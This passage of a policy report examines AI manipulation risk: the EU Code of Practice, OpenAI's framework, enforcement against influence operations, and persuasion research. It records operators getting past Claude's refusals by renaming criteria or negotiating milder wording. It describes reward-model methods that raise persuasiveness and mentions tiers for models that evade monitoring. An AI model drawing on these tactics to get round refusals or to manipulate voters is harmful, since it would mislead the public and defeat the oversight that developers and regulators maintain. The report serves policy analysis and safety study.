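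In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, traced the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which the drafters kept only risks that arise from capabilities at the frontier of AI. CDT argued that a model's reach should matter too, because a widely used model amplifies existing harms. The mandatory list mattered because a company had to define risk tiers for every risk on it, including a tier it considered unacceptable.

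The drafters thought other European laws dealt better with the risks they had moved. One was the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess their effects on fundamental rights. CDT replied that this duty applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many AI developers run neither.

Hugging Face suggested the opposite change, moving manipulation to the optional list until the Code's next review. It saw no convincing evidence that better models play a major role in the spread of misinformation on platforms. It also complained that developers could define both "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves, even though their commercial interests might conflict with public health. Google DeepMind's experiments have since shown that a model can change people's minds more effectively than written material, but they don't show that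 better models spread more misinformation.

The final text is a compromise. Harmful manipulation stayed on the mandatory list, and its definition refers to democratic processes and fundamental rights. Discrimination and other risks to democracy are not on that list, but signatories must draw on them as examples when they look for further systemic risks, and must assess any they identify. A signatory can still leave out one of these risks if it concludes that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities.

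Brando Benifei had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act and signed the letter. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that he and a fellow member, Michael McNamara, welcomed the Code as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would be implemented.

### What a signatory must do before release

A signatory begins with scenarios of how the harm might occur. For example, a foreign agency might use a chatbot to talk people out of voting, or a spy might use a model to win an official's trust. Signatories discuss these scenarios with the Commission in a taskforce. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that the taskforce considered scenarios involving chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. Developers would use the scenarios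 to design their tests.

The signatory must then run tests that are at least state of the art. Testers must draw out the model's capabilities as fully as a relevant attacker could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The tests can use many methods, including simulations and studies with human participants, so both Google DeepMind's trials and Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns could count. Independent evaluators must also test the model for each risk, unless the signatory can't find qualified ones or the new model is no more dangerous than one the signatory has already assessed.

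To qualify for the second exemption, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on tests of both general ability and the specific risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A model like Claude Opus 4.8, which was weaker overall than Mythos Preview but better at running influence campaigns, would not qualify.

After testing, the signatory estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The Code allows a qualitative answer such as "moderate", so the signatory doesn't have to calculate how many votes a model might change. This removes one excuse for leaving manipulation out, though it also lets a company give a vague answer.

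The signatory must also define risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. A signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four mandatory risks. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next one.

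The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, for example by strengthening safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market. Safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks. The Code suggests training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first.

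By the time the model goes on the market, the company must normally send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. An official who doubts a manipulation score can therefore read some of the conversations behind it.

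### What a signatory must do after release

The signatory must keep gathering evidence about the model once people are using it. The Code's suggestions include watching social media for patterns of use and recording breaches of the model's usage restrictions and any incidents that follow. The signatory must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

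This work overlaps with usage policy enforcement, but under the Code it also informs the company's assessment of the model's risk. Suppose investigators close a network of accounts that used a model to impersonate voters, and discover that the model ran most of the operation by itself. Closing the accounts satisfies the usage policy, but the discovery could undermine the company's reasons for releasing the model. If it does, the Code requires the company to reassess the risk and update its report, and the company may have to restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is no longer acceptable. Even without such a discovery, the company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

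The Code thus requires both of the arrangements that OpenAI chose between in April 2025. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July, the AI Office considered how data from real-world use could complement tests before release. The office also stressed that companies should relax their safeguards in response to riskier competitors only in exceptional circumstances. That could limit Google DeepMind's freedom to take other companies' models into account when it judges its own.

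The rules on serious incidents suit manipulation less well. A signatory must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. An influence operation might cause neither, and then a signatory would have to report it only if it infringed EU laws that protect fundamental rights or did other serious damage.

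### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. It describes harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which closely follows the Code's wording. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

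OpenAI leaves out two parts of the Code's definition: the distortion of beliefs, except in its reference to public opinion, and the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers. The second omission matters more because the spy who wins an official's trust doesn't clearly fit any of the Preparedness Framework's research categories either. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks therefore clearly covers that case.

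| What the Code requires | What OpenAI's framework provides for manipulation |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Three broad examples, all involving mass influence |
| Tests of the model | No specific test |
| Estimate of probability and severity | None yet, although OpenAI makes one for each of the other three risks |
| Measurable risk tiers | A heading for a tier, but no description of one |
| Safeguards | Measures outside the model, such as monitoring after release |
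| Monitoring after release | Automated detection, human review and investigations, which OpenAI uses for all four risks |

OpenAI explains the missing tier by saying its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. But it also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it describes three of them. The lowest covers models that can deceive only in narrow situations with heavy prompting, while the highest covers models whose attempts to escape human control can't be reliably detected by monitoring. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, but still tests its models against it.

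A rough manipulation tier would not be hard to write. OpenAI's second tier for cyber offence covers models that let small organisations carry out attacks on a larger scale by removing bottlenecks. A similar tier for manipulation could cover models that let a small group run an influence operation that once needed a government agency. Simulated campaigns like Anthropic's, together with trials on people, could provide the evidence.

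The framework is a summary, and the full version that OpenAI must send to the AI Office may contain more. The Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. But OpenAI published its tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are at least as sensitive as a manipulation tier would be. It also says it is in the "early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation, so it probably has no finished tier to leave out.

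OpenAI has therefore not set a capability threshold for manipulation. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but hasn't stated what level of manipulation would be unacceptable. In practice it relies on monitoring and enforcement, as it has since April 2025.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this emphasis, because investigators can recognise an influence operation by its linked accounts and repeated themes, which don't exist when the company tests a model before release. The Code already requires monitoring for that reason, but it also requires tests and risk tiers. Judging by what OpenAI has published, its treatment of manipulation falls short of the Code it signed.

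### California's narrower definition

OpenAI also wrote the framework to comply with California's SB 53, which doesn't include manipulation among its catastrophic risks. Under that law, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of a few ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
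- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation could fall under this definition only as a means to one of these ends. An AI system that tricked people out of money with no human in charge might be committing theft, and one that deceived its developer might be evading control. But if people used a model to swing an election, the effect on the result would not by itself bring the campaign under the definition. The campaign would not count even if riots followed and killed hundreds, because the model would not have contributed in any of the listed ways.

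The companies' legal duty to assess manipulation therefore comes from Europe.

OpenAI nevertheless uses California's figures as examples of severe harm across its framework. Staff who treated those figures as a minimum could rule out most of the harms that the European definition covers.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer that breaches the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

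The Commission has prepared to use its power to evaluate models for manipulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender for outside help assessing general-purpose models, in which one of six contracts covers harmful manipulation. The contractors' tasks in the Commission's tender, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, include running workshops to produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and building tests that only the Commission will have. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI will also stress-test models under the manipulation contract.

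Private tests would give the Commission evidence free from the developer's influence. A company could not train its model to do well on questions the company had never seen, and the Commission could compare several companies' models by the same standard. The Commission could also use its own thresholds to check whether a company had set its tiers too high.

The work will need skilled people, and the experts who drafted the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough. In a statement accompanying the *Code of Practice*, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also noted that constant deadlines left nobody there with time to follow frontier AI developments.

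### Whether the law has settled the question

Europe's rules may seem to make the choice between capability thresholds and usage policies obsolete. A signatory has to test for manipulation before release and monitor for it afterwards, and a regulator that can impose large fines can check the results. Under these rules, OpenAI had to put manipulation back on a list of severe risks a year after dropping persuasion, and Anthropic now covers manipulation in its compliance framework despite leaving it out of its scaling policy.

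Critics have good reasons to doubt that these changes matter much. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) welcomes the Code's reference to manipulation but calls its framing "too vague". The group wanted a separate category for elections and public debate, with concrete threats such as fake voting records and deepfakes that discourage people from voting. It also wanted specific safeguards, including limits on deepfakes during election campaigns. It argued that a voluntary code could not replace binding law, and cited Meta's refusal to sign.

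The Act's duty to assess systemic risks applies even to companies that refuse to sign the Code, so the complaint about Meta is only partly right. Companies that refuse do escape the Code's fixed list of risks. They could argue that manipulation isn't a systemic risk of their model, while signatories have to assess it.

The vagueness is a more serious problem, because the Code requires tiers for manipulation without stating what should be in them. One company could set a tier at a model that persuades slightly better than a leaflet, and another at a model that can persuade almost anyone of anything. Both tiers could be measurable, but the second would probably never stop a release. Biological weapons raise the same problem in principle, but developers have largely agreed on where the first threshold for them should be, which they have not done for manipulation.

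The law currently requires signatories to test for manipulation but doesn't specify how manipulative a model may be. The assessments are substantive when they include real experiments, as Google DeepMind's do. OpenAI's published entry on manipulation is close to a formality, since it describes a risk without providing a way to decide when a model has become too dangerous.

The AI Office can act on this before a manipulative model causes harm. It is entitled to see OpenAI's full framework and can check whether the framework contains the measurable tier that the Code requires. If the tier is missing, the office can press OpenAI to add one. OpenAI could refuse, since the Code is voluntary, but it would then have to convince the Commission that monitoring alone satisfies the Act.

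## Enforcing usage policies against influence operations

OpenAI has suggested that monitoring after release may control manipulation better than testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on influence operations they have stopped. These reports show how enforcement works in practice, although each company chooses which cases to publish.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterm elections, prohibits election interference, discouraging people from voting, and deception about the origin of AI-generated content. It also prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for work that a person directs, such as internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing.

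In April 2025, OpenAI described its rule as a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. The 2026 wording is narrower, since it permits much of a campaign office's daily work, and it doesn't mention lobbying. OpenAI presents the ban as continuing, so it may see the new wording as a clarification. Presumably a campaign can use the tools to polish one letter to supporters but not to generate ten thousand versions of it. OpenAI doesn't say how many versions it would allow.

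OpenAI also refuses political advertising in ChatGPT, and it now gives images of election interference a cartoon style so that viewers are less likely to mistake them for photographs.

Anthropic's rules restrict deception more than scale. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists the forbidden uses: deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, voter fraud, interference with voting systems, and misleading information about how to vote. Anthropic allows honest campaign material and, in its tests, counts a refusal to write it as an error. A party that used AI to send a million honest, personalised letters would probably break OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's rule is harder to enforce, because a company can count a user's messages more easily than it can tell whether their supposed authors exist.

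### How investigators rate an operation's reach

Both companies use the Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The scale runs from Category One to Category Six and rates how far content spreads beyond the accounts and platforms where an operation first posted it. The examples below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which followed in October.

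| Category | What investigators found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stayed on one platform and did not spread | Batches of 50 tweets, some praising a Kenyan minister |
| Two | The content appeared on several platforms, but only through the operation's own outlets and accounts | About 70 fake news sites run from France |
| Three | The content appeared on several platforms, with some signs of a real audience | Russian accounts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel |
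| Four | Established media carried the content | Pro-Russian stories on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| Five | A political figure responded in public | A Russian hoax in Peruvian schools |

Anthropic's September report describes nine operations and gives a category for eight of them. It places one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

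The scale measures exposure and reaction rather than persuasion, so a post that a million people ignored could get a higher rating than a private conversation that changed someone's vote.

### Seventy news sites with few readers

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. Each site posed as a local newsroom, with invented journalists and a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories to make them look popular. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real newspapers, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

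Anthropic believes the agency sold influence to whoever paid. The sites targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and their 318 articles about Congo mostly supported its government. Anthropic suspected that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it couldn't identify the client and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

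The agency concealed the network poorly. It registered the sites within ten weeks and ran them on shared infrastructure, which let investigators trace them to a single account. On 11 September 2025, the sites also published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it, developed new detection methods based on the pattern, and shared details of the network with other companies.

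The sites ran at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build a real audience. However, its report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had been publishing for at least 11 weeks by then and may have been failing to build an audience anyway.

### A radio station in Bangui

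A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into daily stories and remove signs that an AI had written them. The material reached a wider audience through a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and also appeared on Telegram channels and in local news outlets. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017 and funded it. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

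Claude also did office work for the station. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it recommended which journalists to keep or dismiss based on scores for their articles. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants in order to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

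Anthropic found the operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built automated detection for similar activity.

A test of Claude's persuasive ability would have revealed little of this danger. The operator already had an audience and a political message, and used Claude to replace editors and office staff.

### A hoax that reached the European Parliament

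OpenAI's widest-reaching case, which the company called Dark Clark, also depended little on persuasive writing by a model. Russian operatives appear to have used a fake persona, "Mia Clark", to control a supposed research centre in Latin America. Its local employees seem not to have known they were working for Russians. The operatives mostly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

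The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they created fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials responded to them.

In one report, the operatives claimed to have posed as the regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that a Peruvian outlet had described one such event at a school. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded to a Polish news report about it by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's professed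 supporters.

OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had rated at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities. OpenAI also warned that the operatives took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are unreliable evidence of their success.

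Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut helped get the operatives caught. By asking ChatGPT to write up their work, they gave OpenAI a description of activities it could not otherwise have seen, including many that involved no AI.

### What the published cases leave out

The published record probably overrepresents careless operators. Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid their location with VPNs but then named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. Someone who asked for one innocent-looking paragraph at a time would be much harder to find. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but outsiders can't tell what share of the total that is. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical of misuse.

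Developers can also be unable to trace an operation's content once it goes online. One operator in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three but couldn't trace all of the output to the channels that published it. A low or middling rating may therefore mean that few people saw the content, or that investigators didn't find where it went.

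AI developers can see parts of an influence operation that social networks can't. Operators often use a model to choose targets and write material before they publish anything, so a developer may stop a campaign before it has an audience. This is the best argument for enforcement by AI companies, but early intervention also makes success hard to measure, because nobody knows how far the campaign would have spread.

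### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's election tests measure an earlier layer of enforcement, the model's own response to a request. They check whether a model follows the rules, while the company's tests of autonomous influence campaigns measure what a model could do without those rules.

The first test has 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half are harmful, such as requests for election misinformation. Anthropic pairs them with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content or material that encourages civic participation, so a model that refused everything would fail half the test.

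The second test simulates conversations in which someone tries to build an influence operation step by step.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses to 600 paired prompts | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate responses in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |

Sonnet's score on the paired prompts amounts to one mistake, but in the simulated operations it failed about 10% of the time, and Opus about 6%. A real operator can start again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, 12 attempts would more likely than not produce at least one success. The true odds may be lower, because Anthropic gives its released models further instructions and monitors their use, and repeated attempts might attract attention.

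Anthropic's September report shows the same weakness in real use. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build an election manipulation platform for Malaysia, with profiles of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and about a thousand fake accounts. Claude refused some requests and identified one document as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building.

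Neither test measures how many influence operations Anthropic's investigators would catch. The company could estimate this by having staff run mock operations on its live service without warning the investigators. The resulting detection rate would be more informative about enforcement than another refusal score near 100%.

### Where enforcement stops

A ban covers only one company's service, and some operators appear to use several. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform. Russian propagandists may also have used both companies' models. Anthropic linked the operator in Bangui to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence operations, and OpenAI found evidence suggesting the same organisation was behind Dark Clark.

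Sharing tips helps only if the next supplier also enforces its rules. *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) found public plans for generative AI from those three companies but from no other major platform.

A refusal may not stop a campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, so those operations evidently didn't depend on ChatGPT's help with planning.

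Bans can't stop operators from running models with published weights, but some operators still choose a company's hosted service. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* quoted OpenAI calling it "ironic" that the operators used American AI, rather than Chinese models, to attack American AI. OpenAI didn't know why they had done so. The case shows that some propagandists will risk detection, but not how many have avoided that risk by running a model themselves.

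Enforcement also misses harm from uses that the rules allow. Suppose every party in an election used Claude to write honest, highly persuasive messages, and voters became angrier and less willing to compromise. None of the parties would have broken the rules that Anthropic describes. OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging might stop some of them, but as stated, it applies to messages about candidates, parties and ballot measures. Honest posts about immigration that mentioned none of these might be allowed, even in large numbers.

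A developer's enforcement team also cannot be expected to police the developer, which trains the model, writes its standing instructions and decides what counts as abuse. A business that builds a manipulative chatbot on someone else's model risks losing access to it, but a developer that slanted its own chatbot would not face that penalty.

Developers test their own models for political bias. Anthropic checks whether Claude treats opposing views with equal care, and Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. It has published the method and data so that others can repeat the test. Outsiders could use them to expose a slanted model, but making the company change it would take a regulator, a court or customers willing to leave.

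### Whether distribution is the bottleneck

Defenders of enforcement can argue that these cases show that distribution, rather than the quality of the text, limits influence operations. Models already write fluent propaganda in any major language, yet most campaigns reach almost nobody. If campaigns using a more persuasive model would also reach few people, a persuasion threshold would guard against the wrong thing, and developers should concentrate on finding the networks that spread the content.

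Much of the evidence supports this view. LKM published thousands of articles but had few readers, and the operations in Anthropic's report that reached the most real people did so through state media. When OpenAI published its first five influence cases in 2024, none scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Among the 30 operations OpenAI has now exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

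An Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed alongside Dark Clark is the most useful comparison because its operators tried both approaches. They used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven fake names, and to generate social media comments. The comments got little attention and were rated Category Two. The articles were rated Category Four. About a dozen outlets published or republished them almost 100 times in total, and one of those outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

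But the articles also show that good writing can get an influence operation's work distributed. Linvill told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which he thought a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years ago. An editor who would reject clumsy propaganda may accept a well-written article from a stranger. The articles OpenAI found appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so the fake authors kept getting published for more than a year.

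Bad writing can also expose an operation. The supposed think tank that OpenAI investigated in August published an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition", meaning its traffic-light coalition. *Svetofor* is the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI took the phrase as a sign of machine translation from a Slavic language. OpenAI's models had not produced the article, and a better model would probably have avoided the mistake.

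The argument about distribution applies least to private conversation, where the operator needs only one reader at a time. In another of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude as an agent to imitate a real activist. They told it to study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then had it hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. The group also profiled people inside Iran by details such as political alignment and arrest history.

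Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its content spread only through the group's own media and accounts. That rating does not account for how much the conversations influenced the activist's contacts, or what might happen to them if the authorities found the messages. The quality of the imitation mattered a great deal in this case, and a more persuasive model could have done more harm without reaching more people.

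Distribution seems to limit mass propaganda, which is a good reason to invest in enforcement. But persuasion is still worth measuring, because a better model may help an operation get its text past editors, avoid mistakes that would expose it, and win the trust of individuals.

### The 2026 US midterms

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were a chance to test this argument, but the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic published beforehand can't settle it. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted up to August, and OpenAI published its report on Dark Clark and the Iranian articles on 8 October. Neither report would include a campaign that began in the final weeks before the elections.

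The cases from before the vote mostly fit the defenders' account. LKM targeted Americans, among others, but found little audience anywhere. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI said the efforts had achieved almost nothing. The Iranian writers did better, and one of their fake authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, but they wrote mainly about the war between the United States and Iran and less about American politics.

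These cases suggest that foreign operators were still struggling to reach American voters in the months before the election. They don't show whether AI changed how anyone voted, which would require evidence about voters, including those who discussed the election with an ordinary chatbot and never encountered a fake account.

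## Whether a test before release can gate harm that depends on scale

In this hypothetical example, a political campaign's chatbot changes the votes of 2 in every 100 people it talks to. Half of those people change back before election day, which leaves one lasting change per 100 conversations. With 10,000 conversations, the campaign gains 100 votes. With 20 million, it gains 200,000, which could decide a close national election.

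A developer that tested the chatbot before release would record the same score in both cases. The test measures the effect of one conversation and cannot show how many conversations will follow.

If a rival campaign uses an equally persuasive model and also holds 20 million conversations with similar voters, the two campaigns' effects roughly cancel out. If the rival can afford only 15 million, it gains 150,000 votes and the first campaign's net advantage is 50,000, with no change in the test score.

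The score still matters, because a model that changed 4 votes in 100 instead of 2 would double the gain from the same number of conversations. The number of lasting vote changes is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of people who change their vote and by the share of those changes that last. A test can estimate the second figure and, with a follow-up survey, the third.

The four main arguments against making release depend on a persuasion test are that the harm depends on how many people the model's output reaches, that no natural level of persuasiveness separates safe models from dangerous ones, that persuasiveness changes with later training and prompting, and that the same ability serves public health and honest campaigning.

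### Harm depends on reach

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. These points measure agreement with a policy, not the percentage of people who changed their vote.

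The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would probably need to reach people shortly before the vote or repeatedly, though the researchers leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

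They also point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more in mass persuasion. Their participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes. Few campaigns could get millions of voters to talk for that long, and most of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed struggled to find any audience.

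Cyber risk also depends on use, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds for cyberattacks. A model that can find software flaws does much more damage if thousands of criminals use it than if none do. But a cyber test captures more of the danger than a test of mass persuasion does, because a single attack on a hospital network can cause grave harm and a single conversation with an ordinary voter can't.

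A developer can also roughly estimate a model's reach before release from how many people used its last model, and it can partly control that reach by deciding who can use the new one. If it limits use, the test score can help it set the limit. In the example, a developer that wanted to keep any one campaign's gain to 1,000 votes could cap each campaign at 100,000 conversations. If the next model were twice as persuasive, the cap would have to fall to 50,000, and the developer would know this only if it had tested the model. A campaign might evade the cap by opening more accounts, so the developer would also need investigators who could link those accounts.

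### No natural level separates safe from dangerous

The ability to grow a pathogen is close to a natural threshold for biological risk, but persuasive ability increases gradually. A model that moves opinion by nine points is only slightly more dangerous than one that moves it by eight.

Human ability is a natural basis for a threshold, and OpenAI used it for its 2023 persuasion scale, but existing models have already passed at least one version of that threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 275 human persuaders in their first two experiments, and none did better than the average for the AI models, which included the widely used GPT-4o. A threshold at the level of an elite debater would therefore have flagged products already on the market, although nobody has shown that those products changed the result of an election. That level may be too low, or the harm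 may be too diffuse to detect.

The comparison with humans also depends on how the model is set up. The models wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage disappeared, including against debaters who had practised with the AI that beat them. A developer could therefore get a different rating for the same model by changing how much it writes.

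Thresholds for risks other than persuasion are also somewhat arbitrary. Google DeepMind counts how many hacking challenges a model solves, but no particular number makes a model dangerous. Developers still choose a threshold, and some arbitrariness is tolerable if crossing it has modest consequences.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a roadmap that guides the work of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes "red lines" for extreme risks from a "yellow line" that gives early warning. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous checks and stronger safeguards. A developer that sets such a line too low will do some unnecessary monitoring, but it would lose a useful product if crossing the line triggered a ban.

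At the first level of a persuasion threshold, the developer might watch political uses more closely, and at the second it might give the model only to vetted customers while it studied the results. It could reserve an outright block for much stronger evidence.

### Persuasiveness changes after the test

A developer may test one version of a model and later release another, and users can change how a model argues by giving it different instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such changes affect persuasion. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the study compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control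 group that had no persuasive conversation.

They varied the model's size, instructions and post-training, which shapes its behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. In one method, the main model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second AI system, called a reward model, picked the one it predicted would most change the person's mind.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion, in points |
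|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o with the post-training of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing replies, for open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing replies, for models with a developer's own post-training | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
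| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, but the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from 100 times as much computing power. A developer that retested only when it trained a bigger model could miss such a jump. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect from 9.4 points in the average condition to 15.9, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

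Testers can anticipate much of this by trying to make the model as persuasive as a determined user could. They can use the most effective known instructions and add a reward model, then leave a margin for methods that nobody has found yet. Developers already do something similar in other areas when they remove a model's refusals before testing it. In the 2025 study, a margin of about seven points would have covered the difference between the average condition and the strongest combination.

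Retesting deals with changes the developer makes itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends new tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. The framework is for developers that publish their weights, but the advice suits any company that often updates its chatbot.

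Small open models are a harder problem. The reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many small open models can run on a laptop. Neither a threshold that held back the most advanced models nor an account ban would stop a propagandist using an improved small one.

Even so, the small model relied heavily on the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 persuasive conversations. A propagandist would have to collect similar data, and a provider might notice a customer training a model to predict changes in political belief. But the propagandist might be able to use an open model instead without anyone noticing.

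### The same ability serves honest causes

The clearest case comes from public health, where King contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a sound medical decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one. Both could score equally high on persuasiveness.

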